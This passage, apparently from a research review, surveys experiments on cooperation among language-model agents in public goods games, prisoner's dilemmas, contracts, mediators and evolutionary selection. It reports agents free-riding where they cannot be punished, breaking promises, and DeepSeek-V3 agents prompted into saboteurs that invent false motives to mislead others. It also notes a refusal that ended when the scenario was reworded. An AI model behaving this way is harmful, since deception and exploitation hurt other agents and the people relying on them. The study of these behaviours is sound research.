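Among models that became more cooperative, 91.5% of explanations for contribution decisions included arguments for fostering cooperation, compared with 28.1% among models that increasingly defected. The defecting models cited equilibrium strategies in 35.9% of their explanations and free-riding in 28.3%, while the cooperative models rarely cited either. Both groups mentioned economic motives in most explanations, so concern for payoffs does not distinguish them.

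These comparisons cover few models, and o1-mini is the only clear case of increasing defection. The reasons models give for cooperating may also be mistaken. Llama justified contributing all 20 tokens by saying that higher project earnings would raise its own payoff. In a group of seven, a contributed token returns only 0.23 tokens to its contributor, so contributing could raise Llama's payoff only if it led to rewards or higher contributions from others.

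### Do reasoning models free-ride?

The ordinary models contributed 69% to 94% of their tokens, and the reasoning models 27% to 63%. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not necessarily bring cooperation and can undermine it, which fits Li and Shirado's one-shot results. But all the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so the difference could reflect that company's training. Also, o3-mini agents contributed more when they reasoned more, though they earned less because they punished each other more.

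Most of the free-riding also seems to have happened outside the sanctioning group. O1-mini chose the sanction-free group 72% of the time and free-rode 69% of the time. The two shares were 52% and 51% for o1-preview, and both were 30% for o3-mini at high reasoning. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied o1-mini's payoffs in six ways, the two shares stayed within three percentage points of each other. The gap was larger only in a version that presented the game as a community project, where o1-mini free-rode less often than it chose the sanction-free group.

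The simplest reading of these averages is that the models contributed where others could punish them and kept their tokens where nobody could, though the averages do not prove that the same decisions produced both figures. O1-mini's explanation supports this reading. According to that explanation, the sanction-free group had no way to enforce cooperation, so contributing nothing would maximise the model's payoff.

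A selfish agent might still have joined the sanctioning group if its members had earned more. If agents in the sanction-free group contributed nothing, they earned 40 tokens a round. The published averages then imply that members of the sanctioning group earned about 39 tokens with o1-mini and 36 with o3-mini at high reasoning. Punishment used up the gains from cooperation, so agents had a good reason to leave.

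### Punishing those who do not punish

One answer to the second-order problem is to punish players who fail to punish. The political scientist Robert Axelrod called such rules metanorms. In 1992 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed mathematically that players who follow them can sustain cooperation in sizable groups. They also showed that the same mechanism can stabilise almost any behaviour, including harmful behaviour.

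Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, tested the theory with the diner's dilemma. Four agents agree to split a restaurant bill equally, and each orders either a budget meal or a better, more expensive one. An agent that orders the expensive meal passes most of its extra cost to the others. Each of eight Llama 3 70B agents, divided into two tables, followed one of four strategies written in its prompt:

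- A cooperator-punisher orders the budget meal and punishes agents that don't.
- An easy-going cooperator orders the budget meal but never punishes.
- A reluctant cooperator orders the expensive meal until someone punishes it, and then cooperates.
- A moralist orders the budget meal and punishes defectors, agents that fail to punish defectors, and agents that fail to punish those non-punishers.

After each meal, an agent compared its payoff with that of a randomly chosen agent and could adopt the other's strategy. The chance of switching was 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is the other agent's payoff minus its own. An agent that was one point behind switched 73% of the time, and one with the same payoff switched half the time.

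Warnakulasuriya and colleagues tested two starting mixes of strategies under three versions of the punishment costs, running each combination for ten meals. When the prompt did not say how much punishment cost, reluctant cooperators took over in both mixes, apparently because the model assumed penalties that were too small. When the punisher lost one point and the target lost three or six, moralists and cooperator-punishers took over instead in all four runs. In two of those runs the population kept shifting at random between the two punishing strategies, because both earned the same once there was nobody left to punish.

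The result supports the theory's arithmetic but shows little about language models' willingness to punish, because the agents followed their assigned strategies perfectly and a formula determined whether they switched. With one run per condition, chance could also have affected which punishing strategy won.

### Punishing the wrong agents

Cooperation may fall when agents choose punishments themselves. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, in a four-player game similar to Fehr and Gächter's. Punishment lowered last-round contributions at every model size, by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens, whereas in people it raises them by about 12.

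Poor targeting may partly explain why punishment did not raise contributions. At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment. Some people also punish contributors, often in revenge for being punished, but the models showed almost no sign of retaliation. The 32-billion-parameter model did target low contributors, yet its contributions did not rise. Calling the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" made no consistent difference. The models are small and date from 2024. The program also counted any unreadable answer as no punishment, so the true amount of punishment was probably higher than recorded.

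Agents that write their own rules seem to avoid peer punishment. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed and agreed on rules in 30 runs across three environments, and never proposed that members give up some of their own payoff to punish each other. Under their rules, the simulation or an overseer applied the penalties. Rules produced by an evolutionary search did include peer punishment. An outside enforcer removes the second-order free-rider problem inside a game, but in the real world someone has to pay for the enforcer.

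Other 2026 designs also move enforcement away from peers. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) adds managers and elections to a public goods game and varies how public the punishment is. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) compares voluntary punishment in a marketplace with an automatic monitor that escalates penalties.

### Newer models

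Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran their simulations between January and March 2025, and developers have since released much stronger models. Later experiments without sanctions do not support a general rule that reasoning makes agents free-ride. The newer models in Affonso's games ranged from almost never cooperating to cooperating in most decisions. In the donor game, DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning donated only when gossip could expose a refusal.

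DeepSeek's behaviour resembles o1-mini's apparent habit of contributing only where others could punish it. This suggests that some reasoning models will contribute under a credible threat of punishment, as long as the punishment actually used does not leave the group poorer than free-riding would.

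## Mediators, contracts and signals of similarity

Unlike punishment, mediators and contracts can make cooperation the best choice for a selfish player without destroying any points. A mediator is a third party that chooses an action for every player who delegates to it, following a plan that all players know in advance. A contract sets payments between players that depend on their actions. *CoopEval* (Tewolde et al., ICML 2026) compares mediators and contracts with repetition and reputation.

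### A mediator for the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose a mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. The agent now has three options, and with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 it earns these points:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent delegates | 3 | 1 | 2 |

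Delegating to a mediator earns an agent as much as defecting if its partner acts for itself, and one point more if its partner also delegates. An agent therefore loses nothing by delegating instead of defecting, even if it distrusts its partner. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, because an agent facing a defector earns 1 point whether it defects or delegates.

Whether a mediator can sustain cooperation depends on what it does when only one player delegates. One mediator in the published prompts cooperates whether one player delegates or both do, so a player who defects against a delegating partner would earn 3 points instead of 2, which brings back the original dilemma.

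### A contract for the prisoner's dilemma

Now suppose both players sign a contract under which anyone who cooperates collects 2 points from the other player. The payoffs become:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Agent defects | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Two cooperators pay each other the same amount, so the payments cancel out. A lone cooperator collects 2 points from the defector, whose payoff falls from 3 to 1. Without a contract, the agent's expected payoff is 1 + 2*q* − *p*, where *p* is its own probability of cooperating and *q* is the other player's. The contract adds 2*p* − 2*q*, so the expected payoff becomes 1 + *p*. The agent's payoff then depends only on its own choice, and cooperating always earns one point more than defecting. Any payment above 1 point would also make cooperation strictly dominant.

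A signed contract of this kind is stronger than the mediator, because mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. But both players have to sign first, and larger payments increase the loss from a mistake. One contract in the published prompts gives a player 18 points for one action and takes away 3 for the other. If it rewarded cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, a player who signed it and then defected while the partner cooperated would end with −18 points, and the partner would get 21.

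### The CoopEval experiment

Tewolde and colleagues used the prisoner's dilemma, the three-player public goods game, the traveler's dilemma and a trust game. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust another $4 to a business owner who already holds $1 of the investor's money. The business multiplies its money by four, and the owner chooses whether to split the proceeds or keep them without seeing the investor's decision. If the investor entrusts the money and the owner splits, each gets $10. The owner always earns more by keeping the proceeds, and an investor who expects this choice keeps the $4.

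Tewolde and colleagues told each of six models to maximise its own points. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Every possible match-up of models was run three times in every setting except reputation, where partners changed each round. In the repetition and reputation settings, agents saw the last three rounds, and each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another.

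In the mediator and contract settings, the agents wrote the terms themselves. Each agent proposed one design, then voted for every design it approved of. The design with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. Agents then chose whether to delegate to the winning mediator or, in the contract setting, whether to sign the winning contract, which took effect only if everyone signed.

The table gives welfare for each game, converted from the published average payoffs so that 0 means universal defection and 1 means universal cooperation. The last column gives the average after simulated selection, in which models with higher payoffs become more common.

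| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
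| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts came first on average, but their lead over mediation comes almost entirely from the public goods game. Repetition did better than either in the trust game. It may have scored low in the public goods game because a player can punish a free-rider only by withholding its own contribution, which also hurts the third player, whereas a contract penalizes only the free-rider. The margins of error around the averages are wide. Mediation's overlaps with those of contracts and repetition, and repetition's overlaps slightly with that of the better reputation setting, so only larger gaps, such as the one between contracts and repetition, are reasonably certain.

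Without an arrangement to support cooperation, selection lowered welfare because the other models outcompeted GPT-4o, the only one that often cooperated. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the models that cooperated reliably with one another earned more, and welfare rose almost to 1. There is no figure for reputation because the calculation needs a score for every match-up, and partners changed each round under reputation.

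Some of the gap between mediation and contracts comes from weaker models. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when the winning mediator was sound, and GPT-4o's welfare under mediation was 0.24, compared with more than 0.85 for Claude and both versions of Gemini. In some answers GPT-4o worked out that delegating was the dominant action, then randomised anyway to stay unpredictable. These two models also had trouble with contracts, apparently because the arrangement was too complicated for them. In Tewolde and colleagues' stag hunt, where cooperating is already an equilibrium, contracts raised payoffs less than any other arrangement, largely because of these models.

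With reputation based only on the partner's record, welfare in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 0.54 to 0.41 to 0.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 80% to 90%. A longer future should make a good reputation more valuable, so welfare should have risen, though the decline may be due to chance. When the same partners played repeatedly, welfare showed no trend across these three values. That fits the theory, since all three are above the 50% at which cooperation with a fixed partner becomes worthwhile in this game.

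### What the theory promises

Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediators, contracts, repetition and reputation can all, in principle, work for selfish players. If every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, a mediator or a contract lets them reach that outcome in equilibrium. The same holds for repetition if another round is likely enough, and for reputation if the players can also see the records of their partners' earlier partners. In each proof, everyone follows the plan for the better outcome and falls back on the old equilibrium if anyone departs from it. No player would want to abandon this strategy at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches. With records as short as three rounds, the guarantee for repetition and reputation is weaker. Nobody gains by being the first to depart, but the threat to fall back may not be credible.

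The theorem doesn't exclude bad equilibria. If every agent expects the others to defect and to reject any contract, no agent can do better than to do the same. So the theorem can't predict which arrangement will succeed. Average welfare ranged from 0.23 to 0.80 among arrangements that can all support full cooperation.

The results therefore depended on whether the agents could find the good equilibrium. Their proposals were often sound. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, delegating to the proposed mediator was an equilibrium for both players 80% to 89% of the time. Contract proposals made cooperation at least weakly dominant in 94% of public goods games and 81% of prisoner's dilemmas. Contracts were harder to design for the trust game, where every model except Claude succeeded in only half to two-thirds of its proposals. Voting made up for some of the bad designs, because a group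 needs only one good proposal as long as its members recognise it.

### The agents' reasons

GPT-5.2 sorted the agents' written reasons into 15 categories, much as GPT-4o had done for Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. With the arrangements in place, the agents most often justified their decisions by their own payoff and by equilibrium play. They often cited trust and influence over the partner under repetition and reputation, but hardly ever with mediators or contracts, where an agent needs neither trust nor influence. Inequity aversion, competitiveness and social norms almost never appeared.

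Such reasons are to be expected from agents prompted to maximise their own points, and a model's written reasons may not be what caused its choice. But they fit the results, since the same models that defected almost every time in the bare games cooperated once cooperating raised their own scores. Tewolde and colleagues see it as an advantage that a good contract works on an agent that cares only about its own score, while training or prompting agents to be kind relies on every developer and user to do so.

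### Who enforces the agreement

In *CoopEval*, the program that runs the game also enforces the agreements. It plays the mediator's moves and transfers the points, and no agent can refuse. Outside a simulation, a mediator needs the authority to act for those who delegate to it and a reliable way to identify them. A contract needs someone who can observe what each party did and enforce the payments. The parties also need something to pay with, and Tewolde and colleagues note that people can't always transfer what they value. An heirloom, for example, may be worth far more to its owner than to anyone else.

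A written agreement also has to be clear enough for the enforcer to apply. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compares several forms of agreement in a board game. Two agents cross a grid of red and blue squares, and each step onto a square uses up a chip of that colour. One agent starts with red chips and the other with blue. An agent scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over if it reaches the goal, and nothing if it doesn't. On many boards, at least one agent needs the other's chips.

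Without contracts, the agents could promise to spend chips on some of each other's later steps, but the promises weren't binding. The six models broke 32% of these promises on average, from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B. In one version with contracts, the agents negotiated who would supply chips for which squares, a separate model turned their agreement into a structured record, and both agents had to approve it. The program then moved the chips automatically. This raised the pair's combined score from 0.77 to 0.89 of the maximum.

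Agreements left in ordinary language did worse. For these, the separate model reread the whole negotiation at every turn and decided whether the agreement covered the next step. On boards where each agent needed the other's chips, both agents reached the goal 79% of the time with the structured record, 61% with no contract and 46% with the ordinary-language agreement. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually too few to reach the goal, so the agents still had to trade. They traded less under ordinary-language agreements, and gave the contract as the reason for 94% of their refusals to trade, compared with 74% under the structured record. Wyse and colleagues conclude that the looser agreements made the models rely too much on what they had already settled.

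On boards where one agent could reach the goal alone, the structured contracts raised the weaker agent's score by 68% but did not significantly change the stronger agent's. Such a contract falls outside Tewolde and colleagues' theorem, which covers only outcomes that everyone prefers, and a selfish stronger agent would have little reason to sign it. When the contracts divided points instead of squares, they promised points to only one of the two agents on 39% of these boards. Each model played only against itself, and all but one model played each board only once.

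Fines did badly at enforcing trades in one simulated market. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents each produced one of three goods and bartered for the other two over 200 rounds. An agent could cheat by taking a partner's goods without delivering its own. Programs that always cheated joined from round 51 on, until there were 16 of them.

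| Arrangement | Total points per honest agent |
|---|---|
| Mediator carries out the trade | 1,556 |
| Talk only | 1,209 |
| Contract with a fine of 6 points | 1,130 |
| Agents pay to punish each other | 685 |

When both sides delegated, the mediator exchanged the goods itself, so neither could cheat. Contracts required a proposal, a review and a signature for each trade, and agents completed fewer than a quarter as many trades as they did with talk alone. Of the contracts that came due, 21.3% were breached, since an agent could still break one and pay the fine. This ranking is the reverse of the one in *CoopEval*, most likely because the contracts were designed differently. *CoopEval*'s contracts changed the payoffs of a single decision at no extra effort, while these slowed every trade and left cheating possible. Each arrangement was run only once, so the small gap between contracts and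 talk could be chance, but mediation's lead is large.

A mediator guarantees a trade once two agents agree to it, but it can't make them want to trade. Six versions of a hostile prompt turned DeepSeek-V3 agents into saboteurs, and the most effective version cut honest agents' earnings by 13.3%. The saboteurs cited real trades from the public record but invented bad motives for them, such as a partner saving its best prices for someone else. Other agents could check the trades but not the motives. Trade between honest agents fell by 28.5% in the 50 rounds after the saboteurs arrived.

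### Partners who decide alike

Mediators and contracts need an enforcer, and repetition supports cooperation only when agents expect to interact again. Agents that know they think alike might cooperate without either condition. Two copies of a model facing the same prisoner's dilemma will probably make the same choice, and both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

Suppose the partner makes the same choice as the agent with probability *s*, and otherwise cooperates with some fixed probability *r*. Putting this into the payoff formula gives

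1 + 2(1 − *s*)*r* + (2*s* − 1)*p*.

An agent's payoff rises with *p*, its probability of cooperating, whenever *s* is above one half. More generally, the threshold for *s* is the payoff the agent gives up by cooperating divided by the payoff its partner gains.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is valid. Evidential decision theory treats the agent's choice as evidence about what its partner will do, so it recommends cooperating with a partner that is similar enough. Causal decision theory counts only the choice's effects. The agent's choice doesn't cause the partner's, so defecting earns one more point whatever the partner does, even if the partner is an exact copy. The question used to be largely hypothetical, since no two people decide in exactly the same way, but two AI agents may run on the same model.

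*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) defines an equilibrium in which no player gains by changing strategy, assuming each partner would make the same change with probability *s*. When *s* is 0, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium. Full cooperation is the only such equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma and the three-player public goods game when *s* is above one half, and in the traveler's dilemma when *s* is above two-thirds.

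They then told nine models how similar the other agent's decision-making was to their own, as a percentage from 0% to 100%. At this stage the number was made up. They also told the models that both agents were maximising their own points and that the partner saw the same message. Each model made every decision ten times. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time.

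- Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most, 70% of the time, at 80% similarity, and then fell back to 0%.
- GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level.
- GPT-4o mixed the two actions throughout and cooperated only slightly more as similarity rose.

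The models' written reasoning explains much of this. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat its partner as a separate decision-maker and chose the dominant action, as causal decision theory recommends. At 100% similarity, Claude sometimes reasoned that two agents who think identically would both notice that defection is dominant and so both defect. The models that switched to cooperation mostly calculated an expected payoff much like the one above. A few assumed instead that a partner who didn't match them would do the opposite, which raises the threshold from 50% to 75%. The models nearly always mentioned their own payoff and hardly ever mentioned the total for both players.

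The models also responded to the size of the gains from cooperation relative to the other payoffs. Kundu and colleagues raised the value of the partner's cooperation so that the theoretical threshold fell from 50% to 20% and then to 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost always once similarity reached about 10% to 30%. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 does not change the threshold, and it had little effect on the models' behavior.

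The agents' choices depended too much on the prompt's wording. When the prompt gave the percentage by which the agents differed, Claude always defected, and Gemma cooperated only when it was 0%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated even when they were told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

Kundu and colleagues ran five of the models on four more games. The three-player public goods game was the hardest. Gemini cooperated at high rates from 60% similarity, DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, and Claude stopped cooperating altogether. The models seem to have been more cautious than the payoffs justify. Each contribution adds the same half unit to everyone's payoff whether or not the other partner contributes, so by Kundu and colleagues' own formula the threshold is still 50%. They point out that if each partner has a 50% chance of matching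 the agent, both match it only 25% of the time, but that shouldn't matter in this game.

In the traveler's dilemma, Gemini and DeepSeek mostly behaved as they had in the prisoner's dilemma, except that DeepSeek mostly defected at 100% similarity. Gemma named the highest price only at 100% similarity, and did so about 60% of the time. The signal had the opposite effect in the stag hunt, where most models hunted the stag without a score and a low score made them less likely to do so. In chicken, almost any score led most of the models to give way every time, which is the safe outcome for both players.

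For similarity to promote cooperation outside an experiment, someone has to measure it. Kundu and colleagues told the models that the made-up similarity score came from a source such as a personality questionnaire, a set of moral dilemmas or an exam. The source had little effect, even when it was irrelevant. Gemini and Claude still cooperated more as the score rose when told that it came from comparing two random sequences of coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognized that this score was irrelevant, but still cooperated in roughly 25% and 67% of cases, respectively, when the random sequences matched completely.

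They then measured real similarity by giving five models the same test questions, and had the models play the prisoner's dilemma with the resulting scores. Welfare reached about 0.72 when the scores were based on agreement on the moral dilemmas or the personality test. Agreement on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, was so low that the models defected almost every time. When the models instead judged each other's similarity from their answers and explanations, they gave high scores even on that exam, and welfare was mostly between 0.55 and 0.73.

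Kundu and colleagues rank the better of these scores second among the *CoopEval* arrangements, just above mediation. However, they compare results from the prisoner's dilemma alone with *CoopEval* averages over four games. In the *CoopEval* prisoner's dilemma, repetition reached 0.77 and mediation 0.83, which puts the similarity score below both but well above reputation. The two studies also used different models.

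A similarity score is useful only if it predicts what the partner will do in the game being played. An agent that cooperates because of a high score gets nothing if the partner is GPT-5.4 mini, which defects regardless of the score. Anyone able to invent a score could also use it to exploit agents that trust it.

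## Copying success and training on payoffs

In the experiments with mediators, contracts and similarity scores, each agent kept the same model and instructions throughout. Agents in real use change over time. People may switch to an assistant they hear earns more, or copy its instructions, and developers keep training their models on rewards. Both processes favour whatever behaviour earns more, which in a social dilemma may be defection.

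### Two models of copying

In replicator dynamics, a strategy's share of the population grows or shrinks depending on whether its payoff is above or below the average. If a strategy has share *x* and earns *f*, and the population earns *F* on average, the strategy's next share is *x* · *f*/*F*. If a strategy earns 10% more than average, its share grows by 10%.

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, if a share *x* of agents cooperate, a cooperator earns 2*x* on average, a defector earns 1 + 2*x*, and the population averages 1 + *x*. If strategies are copied in proportion to their average payoffs, the next share of cooperators is 2*x*²/(1 + *x*). Starting at 50%, it falls to 33%, 17%, 5% and then 0.4%, and the average payoff falls from 1.5 points towards 1.

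Repetition can reverse this. Suppose there is an 80% chance of another round after each one, so games last five rounds on average, and half the population plays tit-for-tat while the other half always defects. On average, two tit-for-tat players earn 10 points each per game and two defectors earn 5 each. When a defector meets a tit-for-tat player, the defector earns 7 and the tit-for-tat player earns 4. Tit-for-tat players therefore average 7 points and defectors 6, so tit-for-tat spreads until it takes over. This only happens if tit-for-tat players start as more than a quarter of the population, because otherwise they meet each other too rarely to earn more than defectors.

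The pairwise-copying rule describes individuals instead of shares. Agent *i* compares its payoff π with that of a randomly chosen agent *j*, and copies *j* with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(π*j* − π*i*))).

The number β sets how strongly payoffs influence copying. At β = 0 payoffs have no effect, and at a very high β the better-paid strategy nearly always wins. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues used this rule with β = 1 in their diner's dilemma. At that setting, even an agent that is one point ahead copies the other 27% of the time, so a worse strategy can spread by luck.

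The size of the stakes affects the two models differently. Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves replicator dynamics unchanged, because *f* and *F* grow together. Under the copying rule, it turns a one-point lead into a ten-point lead and raises the chance of copying from 73% to over 99.9%. Han and colleagues calculated that larger stakes therefore help defectors take over. In their experiment, however, language models showed less unconditional defection when the stakes were larger. The two results are compatible because the experiment did not select among the models.

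### Strategies that models write in advance

Selection takes many generations of play, which is slow if a language model has to choose every move. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead wrote complete strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and GPT-4o turned these into short programs. People can also inspect such a program before using it.

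Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three prompts. One prompt described the game directly, another also had the model criticise and rewrite its strategy, and the third presented a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation. In one early scenario, where academic researchers could hide findings from a colleague, Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy, but it stopped refusing when the team changed the setting to commercial engineering.

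Twelve agents then played 1,000-round matches against one another, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After each tournament, the program picked one agent with probability proportional to its total payoff and replaced a randomly chosen agent with a copy of it. It repeated this until all twelve had the same attitude, a procedure known as a Moran process. An attitude with no advantage takes over with a probability equal to its starting share.

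When each attitude started with four of the twelve agents, the aggressive one took over in 4% to 19% of runs, compared with 33% expected by chance. When it started with eight, it took over in 35% to 66% of runs, compared with 67% expected by chance.

The 66% came from GPT-4o with the direct prompt, and the published payoffs explain it. Its aggressive strategies earned 1.81 points a round against each other. Its cooperative strategies earned 1.55 against aggressive ones and 3.00 against each other. By these averages, all three attitudes earn about 1.94 points a round when eight of the twelve agents are aggressive, and aggression earns the most when nine or more are.

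When each move had a 10% chance of flipping by mistake, aggressive strategies took over from an equal start more often for both models under all three prompts. Willis and colleagues suggest that mistakes hide exploitation, because a partner can't tell whether a defection was deliberate. Self-criticism also raised the payoff of GPT-4o's aggressive strategies against cooperative ones from 2.09 to 2.57, mainly because the aggressive strategies cooperated more.

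Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and 500 runs per condition. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over, as a range across the three prompts.

| Model | Equal start | Eight of twelve aggressive | Eight of twelve aggressive, with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2–23% | 12–59% | 60–64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2–24% | 24–65% | 61–77% |
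| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14–27% | 36–62% | 63–70% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2–12% | 22–46% | 52–66% |
| Expected by chance | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Cooperation kept its advantage in the newer models but nearly lost it when an aggressive majority was combined with random mistakes. The differences between the models are harder to interpret because each developer's model also coded its own strategies.

### Large, anonymous groups

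In a two-player match, a strategy can retaliate against the agent that defected. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues studied groups where this is impossible because each agent sees only how many others cooperated in the last round. Their example is many AI assistants sharing an online service that slows down for everyone if too many of them use it heavily.

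The agents played three games of 20 rounds each.

- In the public goods game, the pool doubles and every member gets an equal share.
- In the collective risk game, each member can give up one unit to help prevent a disaster. If at least half the group does so, everyone receives two units.
- In the common-pool game, each member takes either a modest share of a stock that regrows or twice as much.

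Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies per game under a collective instruction (with words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial") and 512 under a selfish one ("opportunistic", "self-interested"). They then translated the strategies into code, producing 9,216 programs. One of Claude's collective programs for the public goods game cooperates in the first round and keeps cooperating as long as at least half of the others did. Below that level, it cooperates as little as 25% of the time. One of GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish programs starts by defecting, cooperates only after most others have done so for several rounds, and always defects in the last round.

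A simulated population of 512 users started with different models and instructions. In every generation, each user's agent played four games in randomly formed groups. The user then compared payoffs with a random other user and copied that user's model and instruction with the probability given by the pairwise rule. Willis, Zhao and colleagues rescaled payoffs to run from 0 to 1 and set β to 1, which made selection weak. A user whose payoff was 0.1 lower copied the other user 52% of the time. Users also occasionally switched model or instruction at random. The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations in 100 runs. Welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible outcome to 100% for the best.

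| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare, groups of 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Welfare, groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |
| Users with the collective instruction, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Users with the collective instruction, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |

The 23% in the collective risk game is no better than the score when everyone defects. The worst outcome in that game is to fall one contributor short, which wastes all the contributions made, so a group of 64 in which nobody contributes still scores 24%.

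Welfare in large groups still collapsed when the selection strength β was four times higher or lower, never exceeding 26% in groups of 64. In groups of four, the stronger selection raised welfare in the common-pool game to 94%, although only 12% of users still had the collective instruction. Most had switched to selfishly instructed Gemini, whose programs manage the stock well in small groups. The instruction alone therefore doesn't reliably predict how an agent behaves.

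### Why small groups protect cooperators

Willis, Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to group selection. Some small groups consist entirely of cooperators by chance, and these groups do so well that others copy their members. In a simplified public goods game that illustrates this, half the users run a program that cooperates in the first round and keeps cooperating only while everyone else does, which is close to Gemini's typical collective program. The other half run a program that always defects.

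Four conditional cooperators grouped together earn 2 units each per round, or 40 each over the game. In any other group, cooperation ends after the first round and everyone earns between 19.5 and 21.5. A conditional cooperator is grouped with three others of its kind one time in eight, which raises its average to 22.6, compared with 20.8 for a defector.

In a group of 64, the chance that all 63 partners are conditional cooperators is about one in 10¹⁹. Conditional cooperators end up 0.97 units behind the defectors after the first round and never catch up. A more tolerant program could keep a large group cooperating despite some free-riders, but then every free-rider would earn one unit more per round than each contributor in its group.

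Small groups would not protect agents that cooperate unconditionally. In randomly formed groups of four, these agents would earn half a unit less per round than defectors on average, even if some groups did well by chance. Conditional programs do better because they lose little in uncooperative groups and gain a lot in cooperative ones.

Group size also changed how much an agent gave up by contributing. The pool doubled in both cases, so a contributor got back half of each unit in a group of four but only 1/32 in a group of 64. The experiment can't separate this effect from the lower chance of meeting only cooperators in a larger group.

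### Why selection raised cooperation in CoopEval

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues simulated selection with 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics, starting with equal shares of all their models. Selection raised welfare whenever the agents played repeatedly or had mediators or contracts.

One reason is group size. *CoopEval*'s games have only two or three players, whereas in a group of 64 whose members see only the total contributed, withholding a contribution hurts all 63 others, most of whom may have cooperated. Another difference is that all of *CoopEval*'s agents had the same selfish goal, so selection could change only which model they ran on, while users in the population of 512 could also copy the selfish instruction. Willis, Zhao and colleagues suggest testing reputation systems and communication in large groups, where only the agents' own strategies supported cooperation.

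Selection in *CoopEval* also reduced exploitation. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning initially scored 1.14, more than universal cooperation gives, by exploiting other players. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56, partly because it was too generous to models that sometimes defected. As those weaker models became rarer, Claude's score rose to 0.80 and Gemini's fell to 1.00.

Selection can also change traits that nobody pays for. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, 20 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered arithmetic questions for money. The program replaced bankrupt agents with new ones whose prompts were altered copies of successful agents' prompts. Agents never learned how the market paid them. Where the market fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. Where it charged for each token (a short piece of text) written, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because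 agents with shorter answers worked through less of the arithmetic. Without selection, accuracy rose to 67%, so rewriting the prompts did not cause the fall. This market contained no social dilemma, but cooperation that depends on careful reasoning could also suffer if selection favors agents that spend less on tokens.

### What ordinary training does

Developers usually train a model in stages. It first learns to predict text, then imitates examples of good answers, and finally learns from preferences or rewards. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared these three stages in seven families of small open models. Copies of each model played social dilemmas for 200 rounds and saw either the last two rounds or the last 40.

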